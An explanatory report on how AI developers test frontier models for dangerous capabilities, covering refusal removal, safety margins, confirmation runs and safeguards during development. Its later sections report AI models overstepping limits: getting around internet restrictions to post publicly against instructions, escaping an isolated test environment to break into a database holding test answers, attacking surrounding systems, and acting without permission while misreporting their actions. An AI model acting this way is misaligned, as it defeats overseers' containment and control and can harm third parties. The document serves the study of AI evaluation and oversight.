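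The FAR.AI team illustrated the argument with four models. The team had no access to helpful-only versions, so it measured knowledge with about 400 chemistry questions from WMDP that the released models would answer. To measure compliance, it had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
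|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 45% | 10–15% |

On this test, GPT-4o and o1 are equally knowledgeable but differ in how often they refuse, while o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuse about equally often but differ in knowledge. A developer who saw only the knowledge scores or only the refusal rates would treat two quite different models the same way. The numbers are rough, since 10 to 15 percent of 39 requests is only four to six answers, and the team presents them as an illustration, not as a verdict on the models.

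One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument that a model is safe. If the helpful-only version is clearly incapable of causing severe harm, it doesn't matter how often the released version refuses. The FAR.AI team replies that measuring refusals still helps a developer plan, because refusals that fail on a harmless model will probably fail on a dangerous one too. That is a reason to do both tests, but the objection still holds for the current release. A helpful-only result well below the threshold is enough to rule out a capability, provided that the variant is as capable as the released model.

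Relying on refusals alone is the opposite shortcut, and it is much weaker. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so a model that withstands today's attacks may fail against later ones. A developer who relies on refusals therefore has to keep testing after release.

Helpful-only models also pose a security risk. They are attractive targets for theft, and a developer who trains one only for testing has another set of weights to protect. The FAR.AI team thinks strict access controls can manage this risk.

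Helpful-only models are also the wrong choice for some tests. Testers need to use the released model to find out whether it deceives its users. The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot alarmed Apollo Research partly because it followed harmful instructions too readily, and helpful-only models are trained to follow such instructions.

### Why the answer depends on access

People who use a hosted model can only send it requests, while the developer keeps the weights and can filter, monitor or withdraw the service. A jailbreak can only get the model to use skills it already has. A good helpful-only variant, which is one without refusals, is therefore close to the most dangerous model an ordinary user could get, and on this argument testers need nothing more.

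OpenAI's testing of its hosted models has been consistent with this argument. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported testing helpful-only models. Neither had reported fine-tuning a model for a particular dangerous field or task, although OpenAI had committed to doing so.

The argument fails if customers can train the hosted model themselves or if someone steals the weights. In both cases an attacker can add skills as well as remove refusals, so testing a helpful-only variant doesn't set an upper limit on what the modified model can do. Many developers sell fine-tuning as a service, usually with filters on the training data, and researchers have repeatedly got around those filters. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*,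 Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 with no restrictions on the data, although it had reported dangerous-capability results only for the version with refusals.

Anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model without having to steal the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore calls for testing the ways an attacker could feasibly modify an open model, including fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b for biology and hacking and kept them internal.

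In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) wanted to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, so they went well beyond removing its refusals. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, giving it access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises in a programming environment.

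The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High either, and the results contributed to the decision to release it. The comparison is a sensible shortcut, but if OpenAI's assessment of o3 was wrong, its conclusion about gpt-oss may be wrong too.

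Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods and computing power, so in that respect this was a demanding test. But OpenAI made its attempt before the release, and attackers can keep trying for as long as copies of the weights exist, with better training methods, better agent software and cheaper computing power over the years. For an open model, the allowance for *e* has to cover future elicitation too, because the developer can't withdraw the model if somebody makes it much more capable.

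OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss-120b would make dangerous biological knowledge more available. On most of its biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would increase what open models could do in biology at most slightly. This comparison is relevant to the decision to release, but it can't show that a model is below a threshold. If every developer compares its model with the best open one, a series of small increases could add up to a large one.

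The Apertus team removed the refusals from copies of every release candidate and also gave its outside evaluators access to them. Xu and colleagues explain that anyone can undo an open model's refusals with further training, so testers have to find out separately how useful the model would be to an attacker. They consider the models' limited abilities, not their refusals, to be the main defence against misuse.

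For weapons, the team imagined a moderately sophisticated attacker working at home. The modified copies produced realistic-looking instructions, but none the team examined were sufficient on their own or added anything to what is already on the web. The scenario excluded nuclear weapons, and also biological weapons, which the team thought would require specialised equipment to make, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who already has a laboratory. Xu and colleagues accept that tests for these weapons matter for frontier models but do not consider them a priority for a medium-sized model like theirs.

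The hacking result depends more on whether an attacker would train the models further. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a commercial security firm, found the models to be of limited use for attacks and well below other common open models, partly because they did not format their output reliably enough to automate attacks. But formatting is one of the easier things to improve with further training, and anyone with the weights can do that training. To rule out the possibility that it would make the models more useful to attackers, testers would have to train the copies in hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, instead of only removing their refusals.

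## When can results from an earlier checkpoint be carried over to the final one?

A developer can justify applying old test results to a newer checkpoint in two ways. It can keep a safety margin, which is enough distance between the score and the capability threshold to cover its estimate of *g*, the ability gained after the test. Or it can measure part of *g* with a confirmation run, in which it repeats the quick tests on the final checkpoint and keeps the results of the slow tests if the quick scores have barely changed.

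### How large a safety margin has to be

Take an invented case. A developer decides that a model reaches a threshold if it can answer 50 percent of a certain kind of question. A near-final checkpoint answers 30 out of 100 correctly. To rule out the capability, the developer needs

*S* + *u* + *r* × *t* + *e* < *T*

where *S* is the score, *u* is an allowance for sampling error, *r* is the gain per month of further training, *t* is the number of months the result has to last, *e* is the allowance for better elicitation, and *T* is the threshold.

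| | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30 | 30 |
| Sampling error | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Two months of training at 3 points a month | 6 | 43.5 |
| Better elicitation | 5 | 48.5 |

The total is below 50, so the developer can carry the result over. Another month of training would bring it to 51.5, and the result would no longer rule anything out. The total reaches 50 when *t* = (50 − 30 − 7.5 − 5) / 3, or two and a half months. That period starts when the developer saves the checkpoint, so two weeks of testing use up about a fifth of it.

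The sampling error is the easiest of the three allowances to calculate. The 100 questions are a sample of all the questions the developer could have asked, and the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives an allowance of 7.5 points, which should be large enough about 95 percent of the time. With 400 questions, the allowance would fall to 3.8 points and the total to 44.8, low enough to allow one more month of training.

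The other two allowances need evidence about this particular model. The developer might get the figure of 3 points a month from earlier checkpoints, but at 4 points a month the total would be 50.5. Elicitation is a bigger problem, because a different harness raised o3-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified by 22 points, and an allowance that large would bring the total to 65.5. The elicitation allowance also has to keep growing after release, as users find better prompts and software.

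Adding up the three unfavourable assumptions is safer, though it may look too cautious. Weak elicitation only ever lowers a score, so it doesn't behave like a random error, which is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. If the sampling error and the elicitation shortfall were independent random errors, the developer could combine them as √(7.5² + 5²), which is 9 points instead of 12.5.

### Effective compute and the early retesting intervals

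A safety margin has to last until the next test, so the first company policies set the margin and the testing interval together, measuring both in effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a *K*-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement equivalent to training the baseline model with *K* times as much computing power. If a developer doubles the computing power and finds a method that makes each unit twice as productive, effective compute rises fourfold. Effective compute is the same idea as Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain.

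| Policy | Retest after this increase in effective compute | Retest after this much post-training progress | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 3 months | 6× |
| Google, 2024 | 6× | 3 months | 6× or 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4× | 6 months | Some headroom, with no figure |

Anthropic (2023) placed its warning a factor of 6 below the real threshold and scheduled a test after each fourfold increase in computing power. It deliberately made the margin larger than the interval so that training could continue during the tests. A model that only just avoids setting off the warning at one test is still a factor of 1.5 below the threshold at the next. If training adds computing power at a steady rate, going from 1 unit to 4 takes three units of time and going from 4 to 6 takes two more, so the tests could take up to two-thirds as long as the interval before them.

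The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* left no extra margin between rounds of testing. Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, and it wanted the tests to give a warning while a model was still at least sixfold below a threshold. A model that narrowly avoided the warning in one round could therefore reach the threshold just as the next round began. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. That fits the usual practice of enlarging the model and its training data by the same factor, which would be the square root of 6, or about 2.45.

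Anthropic also built a margin into its scoring. In tests of whether a model could operate and copy itself without human help, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the warning level if it passed half the tasks. A model that succeeds in only 7 percent of its attempts at a task has about a 52 percent chance of passing it (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Anthropic reasoned that developers can probably improve a model with a 10 percent success rate quite easily.

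A developer needs to convert a multiple of compute into points on a test for it to be of much use. In the invented scaling example, each tenfold increase in compute added 0.95 to the log-odds of success. At that rate, a score of 30 percent would rise to 43 percent with a fourfold increase and 47 percent with a sixfold increase. Adding the 12.5 points for sampling error and elicitation brings either figure above the threshold of 50. The 6 points allowed for two months of training correspond to only about a doubling of effective compute. A developer who wanted to wait for a fourfold increase before retesting would have to treat any score above about 25 percent as a warning.

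Effective compute works best for base training, where loss falls smoothly. Post-training is harder to convert into effective compute, and Anthropic's 2025 policy measures it in calendar time because the company had no metric for it. But the same number of months can bring very different amounts of progress. Epoch's central estimate was that reasoning training was worth a tenfold increase in compute. That is more than either company's interval, and a developer could add reasoning training between two scheduled tests.

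Anthropic found these rules hard to follow. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy (results still published in Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. It relied instead on "empirical observations and rough predictions", and judged the risk to be minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly.

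Anthropic described the risk of substantial under-elicitation as low. One of its employees corrected this in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. A safety margin is meant to cover this kind of error, but the conclusion then depended more on the distance to the threshold than on the quality of the tests, and that distance shrinks with every new model.

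### Testing more often or testing better

After the review, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff would not rush the elicitation. A longer interval gives a model more time to cross a capability threshold between tests, but a better test is more likely to detect that it has done so.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place danger on a single scale. The model's true level is *y*ₜ, and the testers' estimate is the highest level that any of their tests detects. Tests for anything above the true level always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The sensitivity *r*(*y*) is the rate at which the tests detect danger around level *y*. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *ŷ* is then

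*F*(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *ŷ* to *y*ₜ

If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold *y*\* is

1 − exp(−*k* × (*y*ₜ − *y*\*))

Suppose *k* is 0.1 per point on a 100-point scale. When the model is 5 points past the threshold, the testers have a 39 percent chance of noticing. The chance rises to 63 percent at 10 points and reaches 95 percent only at 30. On average, the tests underestimate the model by about 10 points. *k* would have to be about 0.6 for an elicitation allowance of 5 points to be enough 95 percent of the time.

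Bova and colleagues' formula has no term for how often the tests run, but it is easy to add one. Ability grows on average by 1/*k* points after the crossing before it reaches a level that the tests can detect. The developer then has to wait for the next round, which takes half an interval on average. If ability grows by 3 points a month, and repeating a test on an unchanged model reveals nothing new, the average delay between crossing the threshold and noticing it is:

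| Time between tests | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 3 months | 4.8 months | 3.2 months |
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 4.7 months |

With these numbers, doubling the interval and using the time to make the tests twice as sensitive leaves the delay almost unchanged, at 4.7 months instead of 4.8. Anthropic's change could therefore have been reasonable if the extra time improved the tests that much. Frequent testing is more useful when progress is faster. If ability grew by 6 points a month instead of 3, the delay would be 3.8 months with the longer interval and 3.2 with the shorter one.

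A gap in what the tests cover can be worse than a long interval between them. If no test covers danger levels between 50 and 60, a model at 60 produces the same results as a model at 50, however often the developer tests it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing investment between tests close to the current estimated level and tests for more severe dangers. They also assume that danger can be measured on a single scale, which is doubtful for a model that is much better at hacking than at biology.

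### What the current policies say

The latest texts rely less on fixed intervals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. The policy's timing rules don't tie that phrase to a multiple of effective compute.

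Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases, such as access for a few trusted testers. For later versions, Google checks checkpoints at the end of a post-training run, looking at their origin, size and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment if a version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google also believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It may run shorter, automated versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm the model is still below a threshold.

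Google still refers to a safety buffer, and sets "alert thresholds" that should give a warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is faster than expected. It may also update a threshold that a model has already reached, if further analysis shows that the model is still far from the critical level. That makes sense when a test turns out to have been too easy, but each such change relies on the developer's judgment when it has the most incentive to dismiss the warning.

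OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, but to an incremental update only if it brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. OpenAI can't know whether an update has brought such an increase without measuring it. So in practice, following either Google's or OpenAI's rules requires a quick test of the new version to decide whether the old results still apply.

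These triggers suit post-training better than calendar deadlines because they depend on what the model can do. They are also harder for outsiders to check, because the developer decides what counts as "material" or "significant". With a calendar deadline, anyone who had the dates could see that Anthropic was three days late in 2024.

### The confirmation run for o3-mini

OpenAI repeated only some of its tests on the final version of o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes a near-final checkpoint and the one launched on 31 January, which had the same base model and "small incremental post training improvements". Red teaming by outside testers and two persuasion tests with human participants used the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI ran everything else in the report on the launched model, including its automated tests for dangerous capabilities.

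This was a clear improvement on o1, which OpenAI had launched eight weeks earlier with dangerous-capability results only for a near-final checkpoint. The tests that OpenAI did not repeat were also the hardest to repeat quickly. In one, red teamers compared anonymous answers from o3-mini, o1 and GPT-4o, and then their peers and a data-labelling company also rated them. In another, members of the public tried to jailbreak the near-final checkpoint in an online arena that opened on 4 January, almost four weeks before o3-mini's launch.

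OpenAI decided that its conclusions from these human tests remained valid for the launched model. In explaining the decision, it does not show the two checkpoints' automated scores side by side or say how large a change in them would have led it to repeat the human tests. Persuasion was one of the areas in which it rated o3-mini a medium risk. The two persuasion tests mattered because a high rating after safeguards would have prevented the release under OpenAI's policy at the time.

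To confirm that earlier results still hold, the developer would first run both the slow and the quick tests on the near-final checkpoint and decide how large a rise in the quick scores it will accept. It would then repeat the quick tests on the final checkpoint with the same harness, prompts and token budget. If the rise is clearly within the limit, the slow results carry over. Otherwise, the developer repeats the slow tests or delays the release. Setting the limit in advance matters because a developer that wants to launch on time has an incentive to call a change small.

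The developer has run the quick tests on the final model, so it needs the earlier checkpoint's scores on them only to estimate how the slow tests' results would have changed. That estimate assumes that scores on the two kinds of test rise and fall together.

### Whether quick tests track slow ones

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires automated tests for every model it covers and describes them as measuring "proxies" for a threshold. OpenAI uses slower "deep dives", such as expert red teaming and laboratory studies, to check these tests. If none of the automated scores reaches its warning level, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude without a deep dive that the model is below the threshold.

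The o3-mini report allows a limited comparison, because it covers resistance to jailbreaks with both kinds of test. The figures below show how well each model held up, with higher figures meaning safer:

| Test | Run by | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, a set of published attacks | Computer | 37% | 72% | 73% |
| Jailbreaks found in ChatGPT use | Computer | 100% | 99% | 100% |
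| Jailbreaks collected from human red teamers | Computer | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Attacks by users of the online arena | People | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.4% |

On StrongReject, o3-mini was about twice as robust as GPT-4o, but in the arena people got past both models' safeguards almost equally often. The other two automated tests matched the arena better, yet red teamers who compared answers side by side also favored o3-mini, judging it safer than GPT-4o in 73 to 83 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. The tests measure different things. For example, StrongReject counts only the most effective tenth of attack techniques for each request, while the arena figure averages over all users. Whether a quick test matches the human results therefore depends on which test and which human results the developer chooses.

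The table also shows a problem with tests that are too easy. If the earlier checkpoint already scores 100 percent, the final model cannot score higher, so an unchanged score doesn't show whether the model improved. A useful confirmation test is hard enough that the earlier checkpoint scores below the maximum.

These figures concern safeguards, and the evidence on dangerous capabilities is mixed. PACE used short questions to predict scores on long agent tasks, with an average error of 3.8 points, but both tests were automated. In the biology trials that CSIS described, AI helped people write protocols but had no significant effect on their laboratory work, so a higher score on a quick written test is weak evidence that a model gives more practical help.

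A confirmation run depends on whether a small change between two checkpoints of one model shows up in both tests. Even a strong correlation between the tests across many models would not show this, because models from different years differ so much that almost any two tests will rank them similarly. A developer could find out by running the slow test on two or three checkpoints of the same model and comparing the changes in both tests' results. That would be expensive, but it would not be necessary for every release.

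A cheaper option is to turn part of the human work into an automated test. OpenAI's third automated test in the table consists of jailbreaks from human red teaming, which OpenAI can replay on any checkpoint. Testers could do the same with the requests from an expert biology session and have specialists grade only the new answers. The replay would miss the follow-up requests that a good red teamer would make in response to those answers.

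### How many questions a confirmation run needs

Finding no significant difference between two checkpoints is not enough, because a small test can easily miss a large improvement. The developer has to show that any rise is smaller than some limit δ, and the number of questions this takes for each checkpoint is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

where *p* is the score. The first number in the brackets limits to 5 percent the chance of approving a checkpoint that really has improved by δ. The second gives an 80 percent chance, known as the test's power, of approving a checkpoint that has not changed at all. For a score near 50 percent, ruling out a rise of 10 points takes 6.18 × 0.5 / 0.01, or about 310 independent questions per checkpoint. Ruling out a rise of 5 points takes about 1,240, because halving δ quadruples *n*.

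Many dangerous-capability tests are much smaller. With 100 questions per checkpoint, a developer could rule out only a rise of about 18 points or more. Most published pairs of checkpoints differ by less than that, including deep research and the released o3, which differ by 7 to 13 points on hacking exercises. With OpenAI's 477 programming tasks, a developer could rule out a rise of about 8 points or more.

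Giving both checkpoints the same questions helps a lot. Much of the uncertainty comes from the chance that one checkpoint gets an easier set, and that disappears when the sets are identical. What remains depends on *D*, the share of questions that one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong. In the formula, *D* takes the place of 2*p*(1 − *p*):

| Rise to rule out | Separate questions for each checkpoint | Same questions, *D* = 20% | Same questions, *D* = 10% |
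|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 310 | 125 | 60 |
| 5 points | 1,240 | 495 | 250 |
| 3 points | 3,440 | 1,375 | 690 |

Two checkpoints a few weeks apart should agree on most questions, which can greatly reduce the testing needed. But *D*, the share of questions on which they disagree, never falls to zero, because a model often answers the same question differently on different attempts. Averaging several attempts per question reduces this random variation. The questions also have to be independent, since ten questions about the same laboratory protocol provide less information than ten about different protocols.

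A release usually involves many tests, which makes the requirement stricter. If a developer runs ten separate confirmation tests with 80 percent power, an unchanged model passes all of them only about 11 percent of the time. The developer would be tempted to explain away the failures. To give an unchanged model an 80 percent chance of passing all ten, each test needs slightly more than twice as many questions.

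This method doesn't work for long agent tasks. With ten runs per checkpoint and a success rate near 50 percent, the smallest rise the developer could rule out is 56 percentage points, which would take the success rate above 100 percent. This is why AISI's results of 3 successes in 10 runs and 6 in 10 could not show whether Claude Mythos Preview had improved. Pairing doesn't help, because every run attempts the same task and the variation is between runs. Counting how many of the 32 steps each run completes would give more information, but the steps within a run are not independent, so the 320 steps in ten runs provide far less information than 320 separate questions would.

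A successful confirmation run doesn't remove the need for a safety margin, since it shows only that the rise was below the limit. In the invented case, a run that could rule out a rise of 5 points would replace the 6-point allowance for two months of training with a 5-point one, lowering the total from 48.5 to 47.5. The run is more useful for catching a wrong estimate. If the model had gained 10 points in those two months, the run would probably reveal it, but a developer who relied on the estimate alone would miss it. Slow tests need an additional allowance because their scores may have risen more than those of the quick tests.

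### Assuming that the model has crossed the threshold

A developer that can't rule out a capability can apply stronger safeguards without proving that the model has it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply the stronger safeguards and check that the model did not need the next level up. Anthropic expected that there might be long periods when it could not rule the risk out, even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

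Once a developer has made this assumption and put the safeguards for that level in place, it no longer matters for that threshold whether the final checkpoint scores 3 or 13 points higher than the one tested. Suppose the invented checkpoint had scored 48 percent, too close to 50 for any realistic margin. If the next threshold is at 80, the same calculation gives 48 + 8.2 + 6 + 5, or about 67 percent. The old result can't rule out the first threshold, but it can still rule out the second, with room for another four months of training.

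Real thresholds don't fit so neatly on a single scale. In biology, Anthropic's 2026 policy has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The next is for a model that could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind perhaps hundreds of such specialists. A quiz that separates novices from graduates can't show whether a model has reached the second level. That requires harder tests with rarer experts, which are slow and so tend to be run on old checkpoints. The assumption therefore saves work at the lower threshold but leaves the developer with the harder testing at the higher one.

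The version the developer has to test also changes if safety no longer depends on the model being incapable. Safety then depends on refusals, filters, monitoring and the security of the weights. Refusals can change a great deal late in post-training, as they did with Apertus, so tests of how well they resist attack are of little use unless the developer runs them on the released model together with its filters.

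A developer can adopt part of this approach without declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, then defined as fully replacing an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had already promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Its policy required such an argument only for models above the threshold.

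Extra filters are expensive and block legitimate users, such as biologists. If developers apply a label to every model they can't clear, the public also learns less from the label about what those models can do. These drawbacks may be acceptable as long as the stronger safeguards exist, but at the highest thresholds those safeguards may not exist. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. A developer in that position must either stop or use the tests it has to show that the model is still below the threshold, because it can't assume the threshold has been crossed and continue development.

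## Why test before the final checkpoint exists?

A test of the final checkpoint can stop a harmful release, but it comes too late to prevent harm during training, testing or internal use. By then, earlier versions have run inside the company, often with access to tools and sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public product. OpenAI disclosed two incidents of this kind in July 2026.

### Harm before release

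The first incident involved a model that OpenAI had built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited, monitored use by staff revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post them publicly. To do so, it spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries of their own. Nobody was harmed, but if the model had posted something dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

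OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added monitoring of whole sessions instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low severity. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because OpenAI gives no counts and the model may not have attempted the same actions in the replay.

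Testing earlier would not have been enough in this case. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests suited models that work for shorter periods. Internal use revealed the problem, and OpenAI could contain it because access was limited.

In the second incident, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from their isolated environment during a dangerous-capability evaluation of their hacking ability. They broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the models had none of their usual safeguards because OpenAI had intended them to stay in the isolated environment. OpenAI concluded from retrospective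 tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach.

Removing a model's refusals also removes a layer of protection, which complicates the case for helpful-only models. The isolated environment then has to contain a model whose abilities the testers don't yet know. Testers can start by running low-risk tests, such as question sets and short exercises without tools, on early checkpoints. They can then use the results to decide how strong the isolation has to be before they give a later checkpoint tools and a long hacking task.

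Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers. Transformer also describes slower dangers. An employee could misuse an unrestricted variant, or a model could quietly alter the code or experimental results that researchers use to build its successor. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, so a model would have many opportunities to make such changes. US state laws impose few requirements on internal use, so companies set most of the rules at this stage.

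### Safeguards during development

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches the High level needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, one way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and a model that can do that would be dangerous even if it were never released.

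OpenAI can follow this rule only if it tests unfinished models. Its framework therefore provides for assessing a checkpoint during development if forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI's expectation that a model will reach Critical is also enough to require extra safeguards.

The rule had its first real use in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place. This result on an unreleased model changed the conditions for the rest of its development. OpenAI already required monitoring of reinforcement learning and of tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to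 all use with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitored work needs about 20 percent more computing power.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had indeed reached Critical. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before tightening controls, it would have worked on Astra for more than three weeks under weaker ones.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework exactly. The 2025 text calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also said then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it still described an update as future work. By then it had paused a large share of the work on Astra, but some training and testing continued in environments that met its new security requirements.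 OpenAI could argue that these requirements were the Critical standard, or that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. Outsiders have no agreed standard for checking either argument.

### What the small training runs were for

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In the meantime, it did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards, and to provide more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developer intends. OpenAI did not mention forecasting how capable the large model would become.

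The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had first put new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI published no results from the smaller runs there or in its August announcement, and it didn't say what result would have kept the large run on hold, so outsiders can't tell how much the smaller runs contributed to the decision to restart.

Small runs are better for testing the response to alerts than for predicting how a model will behave in larger runs. OpenAI's staff can check at any scale whether an alert reaches the right people and whether those people stop the run in time. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In the incident with the long-running model, earlier models had also failed to post their results publicly, but only because they gave up, so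 a small run with a model like those would have looked reassuring.

A month after the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. One recommendation, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is to use checkpoints from the training run to attack the company's own isolated environments and find the gaps. An early checkpoint is the right model to test here because the next stretch of training will take place in the same environment, so the gaps need to be closed before the final checkpoint exists.

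OpenAI had reason to recommend this. After the Hugging Face breach, it reduced the connections through which models in training might reach the internet, but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. It then set AI agents to attack these services, and in almost every one the agents found weaknesses that gave them limited internet access. By October, OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards.

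In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would prove a sufficiently advanced model safe. OpenAI wants its research lead, head of safety and chief scientist to approve a run. Mowshowitz would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

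### A review before each stage

OpenAI described its safety reviews between stages in November 2026. The main protection differs from stage to stage:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access | Containment |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, and the company's messages, code and infrastructure | Alignment, safeguards that block actions, and live monitoring |
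| External deployment | Whatever users connect it to | Protection against misuse and misalignment at scale |

The details of the first two stages come from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology site. The article also reports that OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days in September, after a model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop output from research work within 35 seconds of an order.

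The review before internal deployment has to happen early because internal deployment is when the model first gets broad access to the company's systems. It also needs different evidence from the review before release. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon does most of its potential damage once the public can use it, unless someone steals the weights first. A model that hacks well and ignores restrictions can do damage as soon as it has tools. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment for models at the High level in biology. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. If testers have time for only a few tests on an early checkpoint, they should usually prioritize hacking and compliance with restrictions over expert sessions on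 biology.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Late testing is still necessary when a model has been tested early. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, the model had done badly at staying within what users had authorised and at telling them accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

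Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects: it pushed ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. OpenAI had tested models on very hard hacking tasks in which they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. It would have been a mistake to assume that such good behaviour would carry over to the next version.

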